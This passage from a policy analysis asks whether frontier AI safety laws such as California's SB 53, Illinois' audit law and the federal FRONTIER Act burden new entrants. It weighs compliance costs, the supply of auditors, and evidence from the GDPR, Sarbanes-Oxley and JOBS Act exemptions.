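The 14% would be a serious burden, but a small developer in the United States could avoid it. A firm with one run of that size and modest revenue has only the basic duties, and a firm subject to the full duties can write itself a lighter framework. European developers are more exposed because their duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever their revenue. Even the light programme would add about a tenth to the cost of a $14 million run, though this estimate doesn't account for the simpler procedures that the European code offers small signatories.

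The table leaves out the cost of protecting model weights from theft, which could exceed everything in it if a developer tried to keep out a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 only requires developers to describe their security, but the House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum security requirements. A demanding standard could therefore make federal compliance much more expensive than any estimate above.

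Incumbents would already have done much of the work of complying. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* searched the frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the measures in a draft of the European code, and found relevant passages. This suggests that the code requires little that is new to these companies, though the study cautions that it doesn't establish that they would have complied. The same documents also help entrants, who can read a dozen published frameworks for free before writing their own.

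Automation may reduce the cost further. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. This would help small firms most, because they would not have to hire the compliance staff that large companies already have. However, an entrant might have to buy these tools from an incumbent it competes with.

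### The billion-dollar training run

When the economist spoke in early 2024, a billion-dollar training run was still a forecast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 cost $41 million, and Dario Amodei's prediction that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion. Costs seem to have risen more slowly than Amodei predicted. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and expects $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Those figures rest partly on a consultancy's projections, but if they are right, the economist was about three years early.

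The relative cost of compliance depends heavily on which development costs are counted. Epoch's $41 million covers GPT-4's training run, while The Future Society's estimate of €457 million for building the same model includes the chips, other hardware and a year of staff. Compliance looks cheaper beside the larger figure. That figure is usually more relevant for an entrant, because investors have to fund the whole company, but an entrant that rents its chips, trains one model and has few staff may have costs closer to the smaller one.

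The economist's claim holds up well for a company trying to match the leaders. An investor who will provide $1 billion for a training run is unlikely to refuse another $20 million for legal compliance. The claim is weaker for a developer just above the American threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run at that threshold costs about $100 million. Such a developer may hope to compete by being cheaper, in which case a fixed cost hurts it more. The exemption for firms with low revenue protects it for now.

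The claim also holds only for laws as modest as those that have passed. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills made little progress, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Compliance is therefore cheap partly because legislators rejected the expensive versions, and it may not stay cheap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new oversight office has rulemaking authority. A cost in dollars also leaves out the time a firm might lose waiting for a third party to finish a compulsory check.

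### Who would do the audits?

Illinois will be the first state to create demand for such checks, when its yearly audits begin in 2028. An auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

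California nearly had a similar duty. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Appropriations analysed would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with the supply of auditors. The original version of SB 813 resembles Dean Ball's proposal for private governance. The state would license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill would itself require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

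Under the FRONTIER Act, any competent and independent firm could perform the yearly compliance audits without a licence, but only licensed verification organisations could judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were adequate. The non-profit Fathom has promoted licensed verification for years. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, its opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares the idea to an independent crash test. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Fathom (2026) praised it for licensing several verifiers that would compete to improve their methods, and for letting the government revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice.

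Supporters of the Illinois law think developers will be able to find auditors. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the 2028 start leaves enough time to build the necessary expertise, and that the audit is modest because it only checks a developer against its own framework. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* calls the bill not particularly burdensome and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their endorsements are good evidence that those two companies expect to be able to comply, but much weaker evidence that a company reaching $500 million in revenue in 2029, with no experience of outside safety inspections, could do the same.

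The total amount of work should be manageable. Even if each of seven large developers needed the heavy programme's 10,000-hour audit, the Illinois market would need only about 39 full-time people working 1,800 hours a year. Cooley compares the duty to the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms, and large accountancy firms did much of the first auditing under that law. Similar firms could probably check compliance with a framework if they hired a few specialists. Judging whether safeguards against a biological weapon are adequate is much harder, and far fewer people can do it.

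A market of 39 people might also support only two or three firms, so developers could have few auditors to choose from even if the state did nothing to keep auditors out.

### How a queue could favour incumbents

The newsletter Amuse on X argues that a shortage of assessors would protect the leading firms. It imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The shortage then has the same effect as a ban. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an assessor on retainer and wait, but a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money while waiting.

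However, that laboratory would not need a licensed verifier, as the newsletter acknowledges. The bill requires only very large developers to use one, so the incumbents would be first in the queue. A shortage of verifiers could still affect smaller competitors if verifiers hired the specialists whom ordinary auditors need, or if customers started to insist on verification.

The licensing rules might make verifiers cautious about unfamiliar clients. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This is a sensible way to discourage careless approvals, but a verifier that had spent three years learning one company's methods might not want to risk its business on a newcomer with a different approach to safety. However, the bill lets verifiers subcontract parts of an assessment to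 specialists, so a new verifier would not need in-house experts in every area.

The bill gives some protection against a shortage of verifiers, because the duty to retain one would begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". Once this condition was met, however, a developer that later became very large would have only 90 days to retain a verifier, even if all of them were fully booked. The compliance audits in Illinois and in the federal bill have no condition about capacity.

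Waiting for an auditor need not delay a product, because Illinois does not require a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model. Its law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor by the deadline but sets no date for the report, so a signed contract may be enough for a while. A developer that failed to have an audit performed would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. The federal bill would allow larger penalties because it counts each day as a separate violation. Three months without an auditor could in theory cost $90 million, although a court would probably be lenient with a firm that had asked every auditor in the country.

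Amuse on X suggests remedies for the licensed market. Congress could require verifiers to publish their waiting times alongside the number of assessments they complete. It could let developers take valid evidence from one verifier to another, so that changing verifiers didn't mean repeating a year's work. It could also write qualification standards that a new organisation with different technical methods could meet, and require written reasons for any rejection.

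Of these, open qualification standards would do the most to relieve a shortage because they could bring in more verifiers. Publishing waiting times would not shorten a queue, but regulators could use the figures to decide when to extend a deadline. Portable evidence would help most with a lazy or overpriced verifier, provided that the two organisations could transfer confidential material safely. All these measures would make it easier to shop around for a lenient verifier, and the newsletter proposes periodic tests of verifiers' work to counter this. A simpler addition would be to suspend the deadline for any developer that could prove no qualified verifier had room for it.

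The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office review the market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Amuse on X calls this useful but late, because a report on a concentrated market comes after the market has formed. That is fair, but a yearly review would at least show Congress whether the queue existed. None of the three state laws provides for such a review.

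### Competition since January 2026

Investment in AI has continued since SB 53 took effect, and much of it has gone to incumbents. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, passing OpenAI's for the first time. But new laboratories have raised large sums too. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, announced about $1 billion in funding in March. A laboratory like that, with investors but few customers, would have only the basic duties under SB 53 if it trained a frontier model.

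The lead has changed hands, but only among established companies. In early September, the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points each in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

Developers of open-weight models were some distance behind. Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for phones, claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which would put it ahead of every other open-weight model in the comparison it cited (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). That was about 12 points below Anthropic's model. Artificial Analysis had revised its index that month, so these scores can't show whether the gap had grown since January. They show that a company from outside the usual group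 could reach the top of the open-weight field in 2026. But Xiaomi is also a very large business, the kind of entrant that compliance costs are least likely to deter.

No developer is known to have left California or postponed a model because of SB 53. The delays that made news had other causes. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In June, the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's most advanced models, a far more drastic intervention than anything in a framework law.

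This evidence does not prove that SB 53 is harmless. So far its heavier duties have fallen on a handful of companies that were already rich, and New York's and Illinois' laws do not take effect until January 2027. If SB 53 has discouraged any entrants, it has probably done so because they expect heavier duties once they grow. A league table would not show laboratories that investors decided not to fund.

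The effect would also be very hard to separate from other influences on entry. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, accelerator chips make up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. A 10% change in their price would therefore change the total cost by 5 to 7%, several times what compliance is likely to add for a company with a billion-dollar budget. Chip shortages, the supply of capital and the release of a single good open-weight model can each change entrants' prospects within a few months. And because the law applies to developers anywhere whose models Californians can use, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

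The small number of entrants also makes any effect on entry harder to detect. Suppose that two new frontier developers would normally appear each year, and that the law deterred one in ten. It would prevent one entry every five years, which nobody could detect with less than a year of data. A better test may become possible when more companies approach the thresholds. If an unusual number reported revenue just below $500 million, or stopped training just short of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that would be much stronger evidence that the duties were holding firms back.

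## What happened to competition when costly rules covered small firms too?

Unlike the framework laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has affected enough firms for economists to measure its results. It governs how organisations collect, store and share personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and national regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. It applied to firms of any size and affected more than 20 million of them, according to a presentation by the economist Diego Jiménez Hernández.

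Those firms had to secure personal data, report breaches, answer people who asked to see or delete their data, and have a legal basis, such as consent, for using the data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a firm with annual revenue of €1 million, the maximum is 20 times its revenue.

Large firms gained ground on small ones in some markets after May 2018, but some of those gains disappeared within months. Fixed compliance costs also explain less of the shift than critics of AI laws might expect.

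### The 250-employee exemption

The GDPR's exemption for small firms covers only one duty. Article 30 requires an organisation to keep a written record of what personal data it handles, why, who receives the data and, where possible, how long it keeps them. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless their use of data is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive information such as health data or criminal convictions.

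Any one of those exceptions brings the duty back, and almost every business meets at least one. A bakery with 12 employees runs a monthly payroll, which is not occasional, and it may keep sick notes, which are health data. European regulators confirmed in 2018 that a small organisation had to record its regular handling of staff data but could leave out truly occasional activities. Even a firm fully exempt from keeping the record had to comply with the rest of the regulation.

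In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and requiring records from firms below it only where the risk was high, which suggests that it also thought the original exemption was too narrow. The thresholds in the American AI laws don't have this defect, because a developer below them doesn't lose its exemption by doing ordinary business.

### Which vendors websites kept

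Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. Many of these vendors receive information that the GDPR treats as personal data, so a website could reduce its legal risk by dropping some of them. A researcher could see which ones it dropped, because a visitor's browser contacts the vendors as the page loads.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all vendors' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal-sized vendors scores 100. If every vendor lost 15% of its websites, neither their shares nor the index would change.

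| | Just before enforcement | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Concentration among all vendors rose by 17% in a week but returned to its original level by the end of the year, when advertising was still about 6% more concentrated than before. Without Google and Facebook, overall concentration would have initially fallen by 6% instead of rising. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of websites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but its smaller competitors lost proportionately more.

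Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues studied the same market with a larger sample in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before enforcement began and six months afterwards. Websites reduced their connections to vendors, even where the GDPR did not bind them, and less popular websites made especially large changes. An earlier version of the paper, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, reported that concentration increased and most vendors lost market share.

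The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. Johnson and his co-authors had only one scan from before the deadline, but Peukert and colleagues had a year of earlier data, in which vendor use grew by about 6%. The drop in May 2018 therefore did not continue an existing decline. Peukert's team saw the websites as an American visitor would, so they measured only the GDPR's side effects on users outside Europe. Neither study had a comparison group of websites that the GDPR clearly did not affect. Johnson and colleagues therefore trust their first-week results more than their December results, which other changes in the industry could have affected.

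### Fixed cost and the other explanations

The fixed cost of compliance does not seem to have driven many small vendors out of business, because very few vendors disappeared from the data. The largest vendor to leave websites with mostly European visitors had been on only 101 of them. Three-quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline, too fast for bankruptcies to explain it. Fixed costs may have worked indirectly, since a small vendor that couldn't afford good lawyers might have looked risky to its customers, but the study has no data on what vendors spent.

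The websites' caution explains the pattern better. A website could be fined for sharing data with a vendor that misused it, so each additional vendor meant more checking. Websites therefore had reason to drop the vendors that brought in the least money and keep a large one that offered a better product or seemed able to comply with the law. Johnson and colleagues suggest both reasons for keeping a large vendor but could not distinguish between them.

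Websites, not their visitors, were choosing which companies received data. The concentration index rose by 25 points both among websites that used a known consent tool and among those that did not, which counts against the theory that users would consent to sharing data with famous companies and refuse unfamiliar ones.

Access to data mattered as well. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by less than 6% among the rest. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the law gives companies with direct relationships with consumers an advantage over advertising firms without them. A social network can ask its users for consent when they log in, but an advertising exchange has to rely on others to ask, which would put it at a disadvantage even if compliance were free.

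The leading companies also had some freedom to decide what the rules meant in practice. In 2018 Google cited the GDPR when it stopped European advertisers from exporting user identifiers that had helped them compare its advertising with its competitors'. That year Google and Facebook also stayed out of the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent choices. This made extra work for websites, but most kept using the two companies anyway. A less important vendor could hardly have imposed its own reading of the law.

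Weak enforcement is probably part of why websites added vendors again. Regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined nobody in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson's team also found that vendor use fell and concentration rose around two later events, the introduction of a stricter industry consent standard in late 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Websites seem to have cut back to the big vendors whenever they expected regulators to act.

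*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, cites the 17% increase and concludes that small and medium-sized firms are at a growing disadvantage. That conclusion is too strong for an overall increase that lasted only months, though the advertising result gives it some support.

By contrast, competition increased in the market for the tools websites needed to ask visitors' permission. Fewer than 20 companies offered these tools before the GDPR. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found that one of them, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market in the countries covered by the law, but new competitors, including Cookiebot and OneTrust, quickly eroded its lead. Cookiebot later held a steady share of 25 to 28%. A costly rule can thus create openings for newcomers, but these companies sold help with compliance. The equivalent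 in AI would be a new auditing firm, whose success would not help a laboratory compete with OpenAI.

### The apps that disappeared

The most alarming figures about the GDPR come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The paper concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. In the paper's model of the app market, long-run app use and the benefit to consumers were both about a third lower with the GDPR than without it.

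Fixed cost is a more convincing explanation here than it was for vendors. Many apps earn little or nothing, so a developer who made one in her spare time may withdraw it rather than spend a week learning data protection law. Losing an abandoned torch app does little harm to competition, but halving the number of new apps is more serious, even if most of them would have failed, because nobody knows in advance which new app will challenge an established one.

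But the GDPR may not have caused all of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the paper had no control group of comparable apps that the law did not affect. They thought it probably overestimated the number of exits and that other changes in the Play Store might explain them better. For example, Google removes apps for its own reasons, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count those removals as effects of the GDPR.

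Some developers may have left because they lost revenue from data, not because of paperwork. Apps became less intrusive after the law, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research. An app that depended on selling its users' locations would have been in trouble even if its legal advice had been cheap.

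It is also unclear how much developers changed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) studied app trackers, which send information about users to other companies, and found no change in their distribution that it could connect to the law. If the surviving apps went on tracking people much as before, their developers can't have spent much on that part of compliance. The study also found that some small tracking companies competed well with the market leaders, and suggested that they benefited from attracting less attention from the public and regulators, as small firms can where enforcement is weak.

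### What the GDPR added to the cost of data

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had the comparison group that the other studies lacked. They used a large cloud computing provider's records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they did between 2015 and 2021. They compared firms operating only in Europe with American firms in the same industries that had used similar amounts of cloud services, drawing both groups from about 37,000 firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones, relative to the earlier trend, and did 15% less computing.

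The researchers then used a model of production to estimate how much more expensive data must have become to produce that change. The average increase was 22%, but it was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms by number of employees and 14% for the largest fifth.

This looks like the uneven burden in the case against AI laws, but fixed costs don't explain it, because the model measures only variable costs. These rise with the amount of data a firm holds and include security, handling customers' requests and the expected cost of a breach. A data protection officer's salary is mostly a fixed cost, so it would add to the costs measured here. Demirer and colleagues think the burden may be uneven because larger firms have better resources for complying. Because the measured costs are variable, the GDPR fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the framework laws do.

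The effect on firms' total costs was small. Data accounted for only 23% of what firms spent on data and computing, so the combined cost rose by about 4%. Data and computing are a small part of the cost of running most businesses. Total variable costs rose by 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for other services and 0.1% for manufacturers. Across all European firms in those industries, the increase still came to an estimated €18 billion a year.

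Surveys cited in the paper put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Large firms paid about 41 times as much, so the cost was far from fixed, but it could still be a heavier burden on small firms relative to their revenue. A firm with revenue of $20 million would spend 8.5% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.35%. The survey figures depend on which firms responded, and $1.7 million can't be typical of very small businesses, such as bakeries.

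The cloud study includes only firms that had already used the provider's services for a full year before the comparison, starting two years ahead of the GDPR. It can show that small firms paid more for data, but not how many new firms the law discouraged. It also leaves out multinationals, the companies that entrants would most want to displace.

### Do the smallest firms carry the heaviest burden?

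The GDPR is only one law, so its results might be unusual. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tried to measure the burden of all regulation on American firms. They used official descriptions of 19,636 work tasks to score each task by how closely it related to regulation. They then combined the scores with wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance.

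Firms spent an average of 1.3% of their wages on compliance under the narrowest definition and 3.3% under a broad one that included taxes. The smallest firms spent the lowest share. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms, and then fell. The peak was 18% higher than the share in the largest firms.

Fixed costs help explain why the share falls among larger firms. A company with 5,000 employees can keep a team of compliance specialists busy, while a company with 50 has to spread the work among less practised staff. Specialists do almost three times as large a proportion of the compliance work at the larger company. Below 500 employees, lighter rules for small firms seem to outweigh this disadvantage. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence that these lighter rules contribute to the pattern, but no evidence that regulators' inspections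 do.

Their measure probably makes compliance look easier for the smallest firms than it is. It leaves out work that firms pay outsiders to do, so a shop whose accountant does its paperwork appears to have almost no compliance costs. Surveys suggest that outside advisers account for only 3% of compliance spending in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but the share may be higher for tiny businesses. The measure also doesn't separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a system, which matters most to an entrant. Trebbi's team also cites a conflicting 1995 study, in which the smallest firms' costs for paperwork and taxes were about twice as high, relative to sales, as those of the largest.

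Still, these results contradict the claim that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. The heaviest burden may fall on a firm that has outgrown the exemptions but isn't yet big enough to spread the cost. Among AI developers, that would be a challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

### What carries over to frontier AI

In the cloud study, data became 22% more expensive, but software firms' costs rose by less than 1%. A large increase in the cost of one input therefore need not matter much to the whole business. Compliance is a similarly small item for a developer with a billion-dollar training run. The framework laws don't make computing more expensive or restrict the data a model learns from, so they lack the GDPR's tendency to favour companies that already deal directly with consumers.

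The apps are a better comparison for people who build AI on small budgets, such as a volunteer who fine-tunes an open-weight model and gives it away. Even a modest duty might make such a volunteer stop. The American laws do not cover these developers, but if legislators lowered the compute threshold far enough to include them, the fall in new apps would be a relevant warning, even if the GDPR caused only half of it.

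An AI start-up that no framework law covers could still lose cautious customers. Under the GDPR, websites preferred Google partly because they were answerable for the vendors they used. SB 53 punishes only developers, so a California hospital faces no penalty for buying a model from an exempt start-up that has no safety framework. The hospital's insurer might still insist on a supplier with a framework, and so might a government department. If legislators made customers liable for choosing an unaudited model, small developers could lose business quickly without having any new duties.

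Websites shifted towards large vendors around the 2018 deadline, shifted back when no fines came, and turned to large vendors again when enforcement seemed likely. If AI companies and their customers react in the same way, the months after SB 53 took effect are a poor guide to its impact. Their response to a first large penalty, or to the first audits in Illinois, would be better evidence.

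## Have small-firm exemptions worked in other industries?

The GDPR is weak evidence about exemptions because its 250-employee limit exempted almost no firms. Other laws have clearer thresholds, and economists have studied for years how firms behave near them. The best studied is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lets small American companies skip an expensive audit. The exemption saved many firms money. A modest number of companies took steps to stay below the threshold, but the practice had almost disappeared by 2010.

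### What an exemption gains and loses

Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, sets out the economic case. Applying a rule to a firm has a fixed cost and a further cost that grows with the firm. The public benefit also grows with the firm, but it starts near zero, so the rule costs more than it achieves when the firm is very small. If both grow in a straight line, it is better to exempt firms below

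size = F ÷ (b − a)

where F is the fixed cost, b the benefit per unit of size and a the variable cost per unit. Suppose that F is $2 million, and that each dollar of a firm's revenue brings 2 cents of public benefit and 1 cent of compliance cost. Firms with revenue below $200 million should then be exempt.

Bradford shows that even if small firms cause more than their share of the harm, some exemption still makes sense as long as the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm gets smaller. That condition fails for the laboratory described earlier, which had a highly capable model but no revenue. Bradford recommends measuring size by whatever the benefit depends on, such as the amount of pollution a factory discharges, and using sales only where they closely track it.

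Exemptions also have costs. Regulators have to check who qualifies, firms have to work out whether they do, and some waste resources trying to qualify. These costs reduce the size below which an exemption is worthwhile, and may mean that no exemption is justified. Bradford also asks why governments should protect small firms from economies of scale in compliance when they don't do so in machinery or distribution. One answer is that the prospect of new competitors keeps incumbents' prices down, which benefits customers who never buy from the small firm.

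Legislators can also give small firms lighter duties rather than exempt them entirely, an approach economists call tiering. In Bradford's example, every new building must have Braille signs, medium-sized ones must add flashing alarms, and only large ones need accessible lifts. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, show that when large firms comply more cheaply per unit of output, tiered rules can make some people better off than a uniform rule would, without making anyone worse off. But according to Bradford, they also argue that exemptions can keep inefficient firms in business and encourage larger firms to become inefficiently small.

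### Notches and gradual duties

How strongly an exemption discourages growth depends on whether the duties begin all at once at the size threshold or increase gradually as the firm grows. Economists call the first kind of threshold a notch, because a firm's profit drops suddenly there.

The table compares the two for a hypothetical developer that makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. The full duties cost $20 million a year, the same as the heavy compliance programme described earlier. In the gradual version, the cost rises evenly as revenue grows from $500 million to $1 billion. Table figures are in millions of dollars a year.

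| Revenue | Profit before the duties | Profit with a notch at $500 million | Profit with gradual duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 550 | 110 | 90 | 108 |
| 600 | 120 | 100 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 180 |

With the notch, the developer makes less profit at any revenue between $500 million and $600 million than it would by stopping at $500 million. With gradual duties, it keeps 16 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, so growing always increases its profit, but the duties slightly reduce the gain from growing over a much wider range of revenue.

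Safety duties are hard to divide this finely, since a developer can't usefully publish a small fraction of a framework. Legislators can approximate a gradual increase by adding duties in several small steps, or by giving firms time to comply after they cross a threshold. The state AI laws have one large step, at $500 million.

### Staying small to avoid an audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. It also requires an outside auditor to vouch for that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted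 these companies from the outside auditor requirement.

The duty was expensive for small firms. One widely cited industry estimate put its cost at about 0.5% of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and up to 3% for small companies. Small firms paid a larger share of their revenue for audits even before the act, and RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that the gap widened afterwards.

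Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just below the $75 million line, which could delay compliance, with similar companies just above it, which had to comply. Compliance led firms to report earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but on balance it reduced small firms' market value. Some companies had probably lowered their float to avoid complying, which would have biased a simple comparison, so Iliev predicted each firm's position from its float in 2002, before it had any reason to stay below the line.

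*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2007) looked directly for this avoidance. It compared companies that still had the exemption with others worth less than $150 million that had already lost it. The second group made a good comparison because a company that had crossed the $75 million line could not regain its exemption just by falling back below it. For most of the period, its revenue and its float both had to be below $25 million for two years in a row. The paper then checked how the difference between the groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the act.

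After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later, relative to the comparison group. Across the whole sample, the chance of being below that threshold was 77%. Exempt companies also invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, and published more bad news in the quarter that ended with the SEC's yearly test of their size. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) also found that firms near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value as the test approached. Such behaviour was more likely at companies with powerful chief executives, so some managers may have been trying more to avoid scrutiny of themselves than to save their shareholders money.

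Of these responses, reduced investment would be the most worrying for competition, but later work casts doubt on it. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) studied three thresholds at which securities rules became stricter, at public floats of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. It found unusually many companies just below each threshold. The 2022 draft reported no such clusters in years when the rules were not in force, or at other round numbers where no rule began. Companies near the thresholds had mostly replaced shares with debt, while their investment and other operations did not measurably change. If that is right, most of the avoidance was financial and did little to slow the companies' growth.

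The number of companies involved was also modest. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected floats from company filings for 1993 to 2015. He expected 1,121 yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million after the act and found 151 more, an excess of about 13%. Almost all of the excess came before 2010, when the exemption was still temporary. The clustering had virtually vanished by the time Congress made the exemption permanent, even though firms then had, if anything, more reason to stay below the threshold.

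Cheaper audits may explain this, since regulators removed unnecessary procedures from the auditing standard in 2007. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when a company lost its exemption, and generally levelled off the next year. Dharmapala cautions that weak clustering doesn't prove that compliance is cheap, because holding down their float may also be expensive for firms. But if avoidance were the main danger of an exemption, there would probably be more of it after 2010.

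Few auditors had the right expertise in the first year of these audits, so small companies had to compete with large ones for them and fees rose sharply. This makes a similar shortage more plausible when Illinois's AI audits begin.

### Did the exemption protect entrants?

Ewens and colleagues estimated that each set of rules costs companies near the exemption thresholds 1.2 to 1.8% of their market value. They inferred this from how much companies distorted their finances to avoid the rules. This method is a better guide than a survey, because companies lobbying for lighter rules may exaggerate their costs.

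In their 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues also examined 21,066 venture-backed companies to see whether the rules had discouraged them from going public. They estimated that removing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised the average yearly chance of going public only from 0.95% to 0.96%, largely because many of the companies were small enough to be exempt. This is the clearest sign that an exemption can work as legislators intend, though it rests on a model of what firms would have done without the law. Removing all the regulatory costs they estimated would have raised the chance to 1.4%, still far below its level before 2000.

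The costs affected companies' decisions to go public more than their decisions to leave the market. The researchers suggest that much of the spending is upfront and unrecoverable, so it no longer affects the decisions of a company that has already paid it. An AI incumbent with a finished compliance programme is in the same position, but a newcomer still has to weigh the cost of building one.

The exemption has probably also weakened investor protection. GAO looked at 100 companies that had corrected published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 73% reported ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. All the companies in this sample had made errors, so it can't show how common errors are, but GAO had earlier reported more corrections among exempt companies. Some members of Congress wanted to extend the exemption to companies with floats of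 up to $250 million, but SEC staff opposed this. According to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011), the staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection.

### Five years of lighter rules

The JOBS Act of 2012 instead gave newly public companies lighter duties for a limited time. A company with revenue below $1 billion could qualify as an "emerging growth company". It could then publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, skip the auditor's report on its controls, and sound out professional investors before committing to a share sale. It lost these privileges after five years, or sooner if its revenue reached $1 billion, its float passed $700 million or it issued more than $1 billion of debt within three years.

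Economists disagree about how much this helped. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) estimated that the act produced 21 additional share launches a year, about 25% more than before, after allowing for market conditions. Launches increased most among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, which may have the most to lose from revealing their plans to competitors. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) examined 312 companies that used the lighter rules and found no reduction in their accounting, legal or underwriting fees. The larger companies newly eligible for reduced disclosure also sold their shares further below the price investors then paid on the market.

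Both findings can be right. Companies may have valued being able to test demand privately more than saving on paperwork, which would explain why launches increased while fees did not fall. The larger discount suggests that investors wanted to pay less for shares in companies that disclosed less.

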